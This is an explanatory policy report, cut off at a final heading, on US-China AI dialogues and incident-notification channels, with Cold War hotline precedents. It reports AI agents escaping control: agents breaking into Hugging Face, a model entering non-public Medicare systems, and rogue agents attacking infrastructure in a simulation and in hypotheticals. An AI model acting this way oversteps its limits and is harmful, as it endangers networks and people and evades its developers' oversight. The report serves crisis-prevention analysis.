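# What makes government channels on advanced AI productive

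## What is a government channel on AI, and what would make one productive?

A government channel on AI is an agreed, repeatable way for governments to communicate about advanced AI and its dangers. It can be as thin as a telephone line that nobody picks up for years, or as thick as a committee with staff and a calendar. The systems that worry officials most are frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. The United States and China lead in building these models, and in September 2026 their governments agreed to open a dialogue about them, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

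The simplest argument for a channel starts with an accident. Suppose a company in one country loses control of an AI agent it is testing, and the agent starts breaking into power and water networks in another country. Officials there can see the damage but cannot tell whether a rival government, a criminal group, or no one ordered it, and they have hours to decide what to do.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, put nearly this situation to four groups of players at RAND, an American research organisation. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking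 down networks. It is hard to do both, so a wrong guess could mean mobilising against the government whose help mattered most. In the second half of the exercise, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, and in all four runs they said that a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would have been useful. This suggests that informed people would want such a channel, but no group played the crisis with one in place, so the exercise doesn't show that it would have worked. The evidence is also limited because 33 of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials.

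### Types of channel

A hotline is a direct link kept ready for urgent messages between leaders or senior officials. It suits messages that can't be drafted in advance. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell China's that the drone's actions are unintended. In another scenario, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has trained a system that is now accumulating resources on stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and Beijing and Washington have minutes to act together. Such a link needs to be fast, but some existing ones are slow. The US-China defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

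Incident notification is more routine. One government tells another about a dangerous event, in a format both have agreed on. This requires a notification threshold, a test of which events are serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would limit it to discrete events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify. Governments have good reason to agree on the test early. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) took senior German, Dutch and French officials through a simulated wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent their time debating what they were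 facing instead of responding to it.

A standing dialogue consists of regular meetings between named officials with a continuing agenda. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four jobs: to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, to exchange information routinely, to write notification procedures, and to review incidents afterwards. Most of this work prepares for the faster channels, because a duty officer can act on an alert only if officials have already agreed what its terms mean.

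In a technical exchange, specialists compare methods, such as ways to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* that the American and Chinese governments plan to share practices of this kind.

The purpose of negotiation is a commitment. A notification succeeds when an accurate message arrives and the recipient understands it, but a negotiation succeeds only if each side agrees to do something or stop doing something, which usually takes long bargaining. Officials in the European exercises found international negotiation too slow once the crisis had begun. Problems start when one type of channel turns into another. Elmgren and Koh say a main American worry is that China might demand concessions just for taking part in a notification channel. Such linkage, which makes talks on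 one subject depend on concessions or conduct in another, would turn a simple safety measure into something to bargain over.

The September 2026 agreement covers at least two of these types. The official American and Chinese texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate channel for incidents.

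### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, and Track 2 talks are between private experts. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts in a private capacity, so they can listen and suggest ideas that their governments remain free to disown.

Only official talks can commit a government, and the commitment comes from a text that someone with authority has approved, not from what a delegate says in the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that leaders' endorsement yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies exist that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Official talks can also lapse. Washington and Beijing held an AI dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and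 Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

Unofficial talks commit nobody, which frees the participants to say more. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements from both official and unofficial talks. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the governments of the United States, China and 27 other countries agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature", but they promised very little. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial (Track 2) series, leading Chinese and Western scientists called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them.

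Unofficial talks therefore have to work through officials. In remarks that Brookings published, a participant in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI said its purpose was to inform governments, give them new ideas, and help each side understand where the other is heading. This is useful, but a government can ignore it without consequence.

### Three problems a channel might address

One problem is that a government may mistake an accident for an attack, or a harmless act for a hostile one. AI can cause both the accidents and the mistakes in interpreting them. Earlier in 2026, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report, prepared with AI's help, that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays this from CNN, which relied on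 four anonymous sources. A channel to Beijing would have helped only if someone in Washington had doubted the report enough to ask about the cargo.

The answer also has to give the victim useful evidence. A guilty government would deny an attack almost as readily as an innocent one, so a bare denial should barely change the victim's estimate of guilt. Suppose, for illustration, that the victim puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 50 percent, and thinks that an innocent government would deny responsibility 95 times in 100 and a guilty one 90 times. After a denial, the estimate should fall only to about 49 percent. If the other government instead hands over technical logs and helps to shut the agents down, which an innocent government might do 60 times in 100 and an attacker 5 times, the estimate should fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent. Elmgren and Koh would limit their channel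 to technical facts about the incident and exclude arguments over attribution. Even so, the victim may well learn more from those facts about whether the attack was deliberate, the question it most wants answered, than from a direct reply.

A harder limit is that officials can pass on only what they know. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July and that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a foreign network and its government had called Washington on 14 July, an American official could have sincerely but wrongly denied any involvement.

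A second problem is missing knowledge. One country's laboratories may have found a dangerous flaw, or a better way to test for it, that the other's don't know about. A channel for sharing such findings works more like a scientific exchange than an alarm. Governments also want to learn about their rivals. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told Chow (2026) that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument probably helps win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say less in them.

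The last problem is competitive pressure, the incentive to develop or release AI faster and with less care because a rival might get ahead. Ruhl warns that rigorous testing "may fall by the wayside as competition heats up". Analysts at RAND describe national competition over AI as five related races, with the race to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) separate from the race to manage large-scale AI risk. Two governments could help each other manage risk while competing as hard as they can on capability.

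Measures that prevent misreading do not necessarily reduce competitive pressure. When a runaway agent damages foreign networks, both governments want to avoid fighting over an accident, but one of them doesn't know it was an accident. If it learns this in a form it can believe, the danger largely passes. Governments in a race may already have all the facts. Each can know exactly what the other's laboratories are doing, trust every word on the hotline, and still shorten its safety tests because it considers coming second worse than a somewhat higher chance of disaster. Better information does not relieve that pressure and can increase it. For example, a government that reports the escape of one of its models also reveals something about the model's capabilities, and a rival that had thought itself ahead may speed up.

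Talks can ease the pressure to race when the fear behind it rests on a mistake, such as when a government overestimates its rival's lead and would take more care if it knew the truth. Researchers have defined these conditions more exactly in formal models of technology races. If nobody slows the race, governments will also need the hotline more often, because skipped tests make accidents more likely.

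Most advocates of US-China channels do not claim that these would end the AI race. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary arrangement that imposes no enforceable commitments and gives neither side an advantage. A channel on those terms has a fair chance of helping the two governments avoid misreading each other, but it would not directly change what either stands to gain by going faster.

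### A scale of success

Channels have such different aims that asking whether one worked is too coarse. Five steps, ordered from least to most ambitious, make the question more precise.

| Step | What has to happen | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The channel exists | Each government names an office, and the line or meeting functions | A published agreement, a test message, a first meeting |
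| Governments use it | Officials send messages or meet, including when relations are bad | Logs, official summaries, memoirs |
| It changes beliefs | The receiving side revises its view of an event, a risk or the rival's intentions | Internal assessments from before and after the message |
| It changes conduct | A government acts differently: it holds fire, repairs a flaw, delays a release | Decisions, with grounds for thinking that the message caused them |
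| It lowers competitive pressure | Governments and companies have less reason to trade care for speed | Longer testing or slower releases, with reduced fear of the rival as the cause |

Announced channels tend to get more credit than they deserve. In mid-November 2026, EconoTimes described the US-China alert channel as still under development, so it had not reached even the first step. Ruhl says that setting up a hotline "won't be enough" and that both parties will have to use it.

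The steps measure how far a channel's influence reaches, but that influence can be harmful. A message that convinces a government that its rival is about to pull ahead changes beliefs, and perhaps conduct, for the worse. A channel is productive if it changes beliefs or conduct for the better on the problem its founders set out to solve. By that standard, a hotline that prevents one mistaken retaliation in thirty years is highly productive, even if the race continues unchanged. Talks that governments present as a way to slow the race have to meet the harder test of reducing competitive pressure.

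### Why the evidence is thin

Outsiders can usually check whether a channel exists, and sometimes whether governments use it. It is harder to learn more, because most crisis messages are classified, as Ruhl points out, and public accounts often come from people with an interest in how events are portrayed. Even complete logs would show only what one side sent. To learn how the other side interpreted it, historians need the recipient's internal papers, which may stay closed for decades.

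Nobody can also observe how the same crisis would have gone without the channel. Ruhl cites the autumn of 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart over the defence telephone link that none was coming. No war followed, but quite possibly none would have followed without the call, and the public record does not establish how much it changed minds in Beijing.

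Simple comparisons between countries with and without hotlines do not reliably show whether hotlines help. Governments tend to set up channels when relations are improving, and better relations make crises easier to settle with or without a hotline. They also set them up after a bad scare, between rivals who are unusually likely to have another, which may make a hotline look useless even if it helps. An unused line is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that nothing happened, that officials preferred another route, or that one side refused to answer.

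Exercises can fill part of the gap. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis many times, give half the groups a working line to the other side, and compare what the groups decide. Smith and colleagues plan a similar test of other remedies. In future runs, players may get a tool for quickly tracing a cyberattack to its source. Players in a two-hour game do not face the fear or the domestic politics of a real emergency. Researchers would also learn more about beliefs and choices in a crisis than about competitive pressure, which builds up over years.

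## What have the United States and China set up so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had publicly promised each other a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The promises appear in two short summaries, which the governments published separately after a summit in September. Neither is a treaty or a signed memorandum. Most other details come from speeches and interviews by one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and they carry less weight than the wording that both governments published.

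### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want a link between the two capitals for AI emergencies, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In May 2024, the two governments sent delegations to Geneva. Four people who attended recalled that the large American team arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese officials dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic.

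Each side also brought a complaint that the other didn't want to discuss. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The timing probably hurt as well, because a US presidential election was months away and Chinese officials had little reason to settle anything with an administration that might soon leave office. The governments did not hold another AI dialogue for more than two years.

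In Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Biden and Xi made one narrow statement on AI, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Popular accounts often overstate this. *US and China Resume AI Talks Amid Breakthrough Fears* (2026), a blog article, describes a deal to keep AI out of nuclear weapons command, which would be much broader. The Lima wording still allows a government to use AI to interpret radar data or rank targets, as long as a person makes the final decision. The statement included no means of verification and did not create a channel between the two governments.

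### What changed Washington's attitude

Donald Trump decided to open talks in 2026 even though, as Berkowitz noted, he has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

One likely cause is the hacking ability of the newest models. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in that ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. A Chinese AI agent that could break into well-defended networks would endanger Americans even if nobody in Beijing meant any harm. Observers saw China's best models as only slightly behind, so American officials could expect a Chinese equivalent before long. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May.

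That sequence makes it plausible that Mythos influenced the decision, but there is little other public evidence of a direct link. The two governments were also already repairing their trade relations, and the officials who handled trade took on AI as well, so an AI dialogue may have been easy to add to the list of summit results. Mythos and the improving trade relations probably both played a part.

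Events over the summer help explain why Washington then asked for an alert system as well as talks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took days to learn that its own agents were responsible. By September, prominent figures in technology and politics were calling for stricter regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a slowdown for safety's sake and warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

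The administration had become willing to talk to Beijing, but not much more willing to restrict American companies. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

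### From Beijing in May to New York in September

After the May summit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch government-to-government talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed the plan informally. In July, Reuters reported, citing five unnamed sources, that Bessent would lead an American delegation to talks in September. Quartz (2026), relaying the story, added that the governments had not yet settled the dates, participants and agenda.

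On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports both the meeting and his remarks. Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). Bessent and He are both economic officials, so other people will have to do the technical work.

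It then became unclear whether China had agreed to the alert system. As of Monday 21 September, Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The same day, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open an "incident line", as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). On Friday, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The two governments first put a shared commitment in writing when the White House published its summary late that night and China followed on Saturday.

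Analysts disagreed about how much trust such a system needs. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought an alert system could come before trust, because it requires only that both sides admit to shared vulnerabilities. Sun's view fits a simple alert better, because a government can benefit from hearing that a rival's AI agent has escaped even if it doubts everything else the rival says. Chen's point is stronger for the dialogue, where officials would have to discuss weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

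### The September texts compared

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the American account of the summit, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its sentences on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which lists AI seventh of eight items.

| Point | White House text | Chinese government text |
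| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" in place of "SI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | They "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
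| Word for the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |
| Areas of work | None beyond risks and benefits | None beyond risks and benefits |

The sentences match so closely that negotiators almost certainly drafted them together. In both versions, the governments have yet to build the incident channel. The phrase "next exchange" implies that they counted the New York meeting as the first.

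The most visible difference is the name. Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that Xi had agreed to the new term, "superintelligence" (SI), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI" in its summary and later statements. The difference could matter because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense might not report the failure of an ordinary model. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so he probably didn't intend the narrower meaning, but a shared definition would remove the doubt.

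A larger difference appeared on November 10, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that China's public summary had listed neither subject. Xi has himself endorsed human control, so the governments at least share that aim. Testing before release looks more like an American request than an agreed item.

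According to a commentary from CISS, Tsinghua University's security research centre, China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the renewed dialogue, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed items.

### What Chinese leaders have said about losing control

Chinese leaders now talk about controlling AI in terms that would have suited the American delegation in Geneva. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that people must keep control of the technology and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking. Sputnik's Chinese service (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) reported both remarks in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”*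 (2026).

Xi's remarks should make it easier for Chinese officials to discuss runaway AI with Americans, since they no longer have to treat it as a foreign preoccupation. But the remarks don't commit China to warning anyone. Xi's 2025 call for emergency response concerned China's own preparations, and a government can get very good at detecting emergencies at home without telling its rivals about them. In September Xi also said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was probably referring to American technology restrictions, which would mean China still has the complaint it brought to Geneva.

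Beijing also wants the bilateral talks to remain secondary to the United Nations. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that on 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether the new mechanism, with its limited focus on safety and alerts, mostly reflected American thinking, and whether China was changing its position. Guo did not answer directly. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and said that China was also willing to keep in touch with the United States through the dialogue. Although Kratsios rejects global governance and Guo recommends it, both can accept a limited channel between the two governments.

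### Did the November exchange take place?

The presidents met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks and communication there, and in his November speech he said the meeting would advance the dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI exchange.

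The presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, but wrote that "the two sides agreed" on a general plan for improving relations. It did not mention a session of the AI dialogue or the incident channel.

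The evidence does not establish that the AI dialogue met separately in November. The presidents' conversation most likely served as the promised exchange, perhaps with some unannounced discussion among officials. Its known results were a phrase about guardrails, with no public details, and a Chinese statement of principle.

The two armed forces' working group on crisis communication, which is separate from the AI dialogue, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The September summit had also produced a promise to conclude a military memorandum on crisis communication. The AI dialogue has no comparable series of dated meetings yet.

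### What the governments had left open

In its 17 November article, EconoTimes found that public statements still left out most of what an official would need in order to send or answer an alert. The gaps were these:

- Staffing: neither government had said which office would send and receive alerts.
- Threshold: neither had said which incidents would count. Bessent spoke only of a "serious" incident involving a country's models.
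- Response time: Bessent wanted swift notice, but the governments had published no deadline for sending an alert or for answering one.
- Duties after an alert: nobody had said whether the sender must answer questions or help to contain the damage, or what the recipient should do with the warning.

The role of companies was also unclear. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Companies run the most advanced models and will usually see a failure first, so a government can't give quick notice of one unless the company reports it quickly.

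An incident disclosed by OpenAI shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the event would probably have fallen below the threshold that Elmgren and Koh propose, because it endangered nobody's life or property. Chinese officials who found an American model inside a government system might still have regarded it as a threat to national security, the test Bessent mentioned in September. If Washington stayed silent because it was applying Elmgren and Koh's stricter threshold, Beijing could take the silence as a sign of guilt.

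### Where this stands on the five-step scale

The dialogue has reached the first step, existence, because both governments have acknowledged it in writing and Bessent and He have met. The evidence that it has reached the second step, use, is weak. The presidents returned to the subject in November, but that step includes meeting when relations are bad, and relations were friendly in the autumn of 2026. They may soon worsen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the truce.

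The incident channel is still short of the first step, since neither government has named an office or announced a test message.

There is little sign that the talks have changed beliefs, let alone conduct or competitive pressure. Chinese officials seem to take loss of control more seriously than their delegation did in Geneva, and Trump went from reluctance about guardrails in September to accepting some in November, but these shifts may have other causes. Xi called for early warning and emergency response more than a year before the new dialogue began, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave both governments reasons to worry that were unrelated to the talks.

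## Why did the Cold War channels between Washington and Moscow get used?

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union set up four channels to reduce the risk of a war that neither wanted. Their leaders had a hotline, and a later agreement listed nuclear accidents and alarms that they should report over it. Their navies met every year to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, and two offices exchanged notices about weapons. The governments used some of these channels far more than others. The hotline carried about twenty messages in its best-documented crisis, while the offices handled roughly 2,000 notices a year in the 2010s.

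### The hotline (1963)

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 prompted the hotline. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) recounts that President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and that some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended. Washington proposed a direct link that December, Moscow accepted in April 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. On the day the two governments signed the agreement, Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

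The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) provided for teleprinters in both capitals, a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and each side gave the other teleprinters that printed its own alphabet. Text was slower than speech but safer. A leader on the telephone would have depended on an interpreter working at speed, and might have answered in anger. With a written message, translators could check a doubtful word, advisers could discuss the reply, and both governments kept the same record.

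Military operators and translators staffed the American terminal in the Pentagon around the clock. Operators at the two ends exchanged test messages every hour, so they would normally discover a fault before the link was needed in a crisis. Each government also had to make sure messages reached its leader promptly. Neither had to list in advance the situations that would justify a message. An American working paper of December 1962 had argued against such a list and suggested only that leaders reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy.

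The best-documented use was in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Moscow backed the Arab side and Washington backed Israel, and according to Miller they exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. President Lyndon Johnson assured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the United States also wanted the fighting to end. The official American history published with the *Memorandum of Understanding* adds that Johnson's government used the line to keep Moscow from misreading US fleet movements in the Mediterranean.

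The tone changed on 10 June, when Kosygin warned that if Israel did not stop within hours, the superpowers might clash, with catastrophic results. Johnson thought he had to look tough and ordered the fleet closer to Syria. The crisis then eased, partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse when Kosygin sent his threat. This may slightly overstate the hotline's effect, since Kosygin could have sent the threat through an embassy, but the hotline did deliver it faster and left the leaders less time to calm down.

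Later leaders also used the hotline to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the 1971 India-Pakistan war to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed he sent his toughest message over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The official history records that the governments used the hotline again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but does not give the number of messages or their content. The most alarming message of that war was a letter of 24 October in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might act alone in the Middle East. His ambassador read it to Kissinger over an ordinary telephone rather than the hotline. In response, Washington raised the alert level of its forces.

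### The agreement on nuclear accidents (1971)

Negotiators worked out the accidents agreement alongside the first talks on limiting strategic missiles, not in response to any single crisis. The two governments signed it on 30 September 1971, together with an agreement to add satellite links to the hotline. They had reason to worry about accidents, because American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

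Under the agreement, each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off one of its nuclear weapons and could create a risk of nuclear war. The same duty applied when its missile warning system detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement created no new office, and urgent messages were to go over the hotline.

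This channel is the closest of the four to the incident notification that Washington and Beijing now propose for AI, because governments were supposed to use it to report their own failures. It also has the weakest record of use. Launch notices became routine, but no accident notice appears to be well documented. According to some accounts, Moscow used the hotline in December 1984 to explain a stray missile that crashed in Finland, but there is little evidence for this. There may have been no accident serious enough to report, or officials may have kept quiet about serious accidents because reporting one would mean admitting a weakness in their most secret forces.

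### The Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972)

American and Soviet warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Captains deliberately bumped the other side's ships and staged mock attacks, and pilots flew low over enemy decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the aircraft carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. Soviet warships had also collided with an American destroyer, the USS Walker, in the Sea of Japan. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes these events as the groundwork for the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

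Washington proposed talks in 1968, and Moscow accepted in late 1970. The two sides disagreed mainly over distance, the historian Richard Moss writes in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. Moscow gave way on the understanding that they could return to the question, but they had still not settled it 45 years later. The heads of the two navies, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

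The rules were practical. Ships watching the other side had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Captains could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine powerful lights at the other side's bridge. They had to use agreed signals, and both navies had to warn shipping and aircraft before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. Complaints went through naval attachés, the officers who represent their navy at an embassy. Delegations from the two navies met each year to review that year's incidents.

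According to Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain, the number of incidents between American and Soviet forces at sea fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. He was arguing against a similar agreement with China, so he was not promoting such agreements in general. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war, but the two navies had no serious incident.

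The count is less reliable than it looks. Bogart's review, *Incidents at Sea*, notes that the historian David Winkler's book on naval confrontations from 1945 to 2016 lists only about 250 hostile encounters. A figure of 100 a year must therefore include many lesser events, and officers may have become more or less willing to report these once an agreement existed. The quiet autumn of 1973 is better evidence, because a collision between warships is hard to overlook.

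The agreement was tested harder in 1980. Four months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and American officials counted eight Soviet violations of the agreement in April alone. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that Moscow might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation. Cifrino also pointed out that the review was the place for the Americans to complain about the recent Soviet violations.

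The delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish entertainment of earlier years. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The reviews continued in 1981, 1982 and 1983. After the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". In response to a Soviet complaint, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

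### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987)

In 1982, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow because they feared that growing arsenals and worsening relations could lead to nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in 1985 to study the idea, and their foreign ministers signed an agreement in September 1987.

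The Centers created by the 1987 agreement were more modest than the senators had proposed. Their main job was to deliver notices required by other agreements, starting with missile launch notices under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. According to the commentary in the U.S. State Department's edition of the 1987 agreement, they were not meant to manage crises, which remained a matter for diplomats and the hotline. The governments agreed on the format of each notice and kept the contents confidential, and the two Centers had to meet at least once a year. Either side could also send extra messages as a sign of goodwill.

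Diplomats, civil servants and technicians run the American Center in the State Department day and night, while Moscow put its Center in the Defence Ministry. Typical messages are dull, such as an announcement of an inspection, a report that one side has destroyed a missile, or a notice that a heavy bomber has been outside its home country for more than 24 hours.

The channels were used mainly because treaties required the two governments to exchange messages. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) reports that the Centers exchanged 1,800 messages in their first nine months, almost all of them required by a new treaty that banned medium-range missiles. Traffic was almost as heavy under New START, a treaty on long-range weapons that took effect in February 2011. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reports a total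 of 23,609 notices under that treaty by 7 April 2022, or about 2,100 a year.

The Centers proved useful outside this routine after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American forces went to their highest state of alert. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the Washington Center tell its Russian counterpart that the alert was a response to a national emergency and not aimed at Russia. President Vladimir Putin also telephoned the White House that day, so the message was not Moscow's only reassurance. But the message took little effort to send, because staff at both ends handled each other's messages every day.

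### Did the channels prevent anything?

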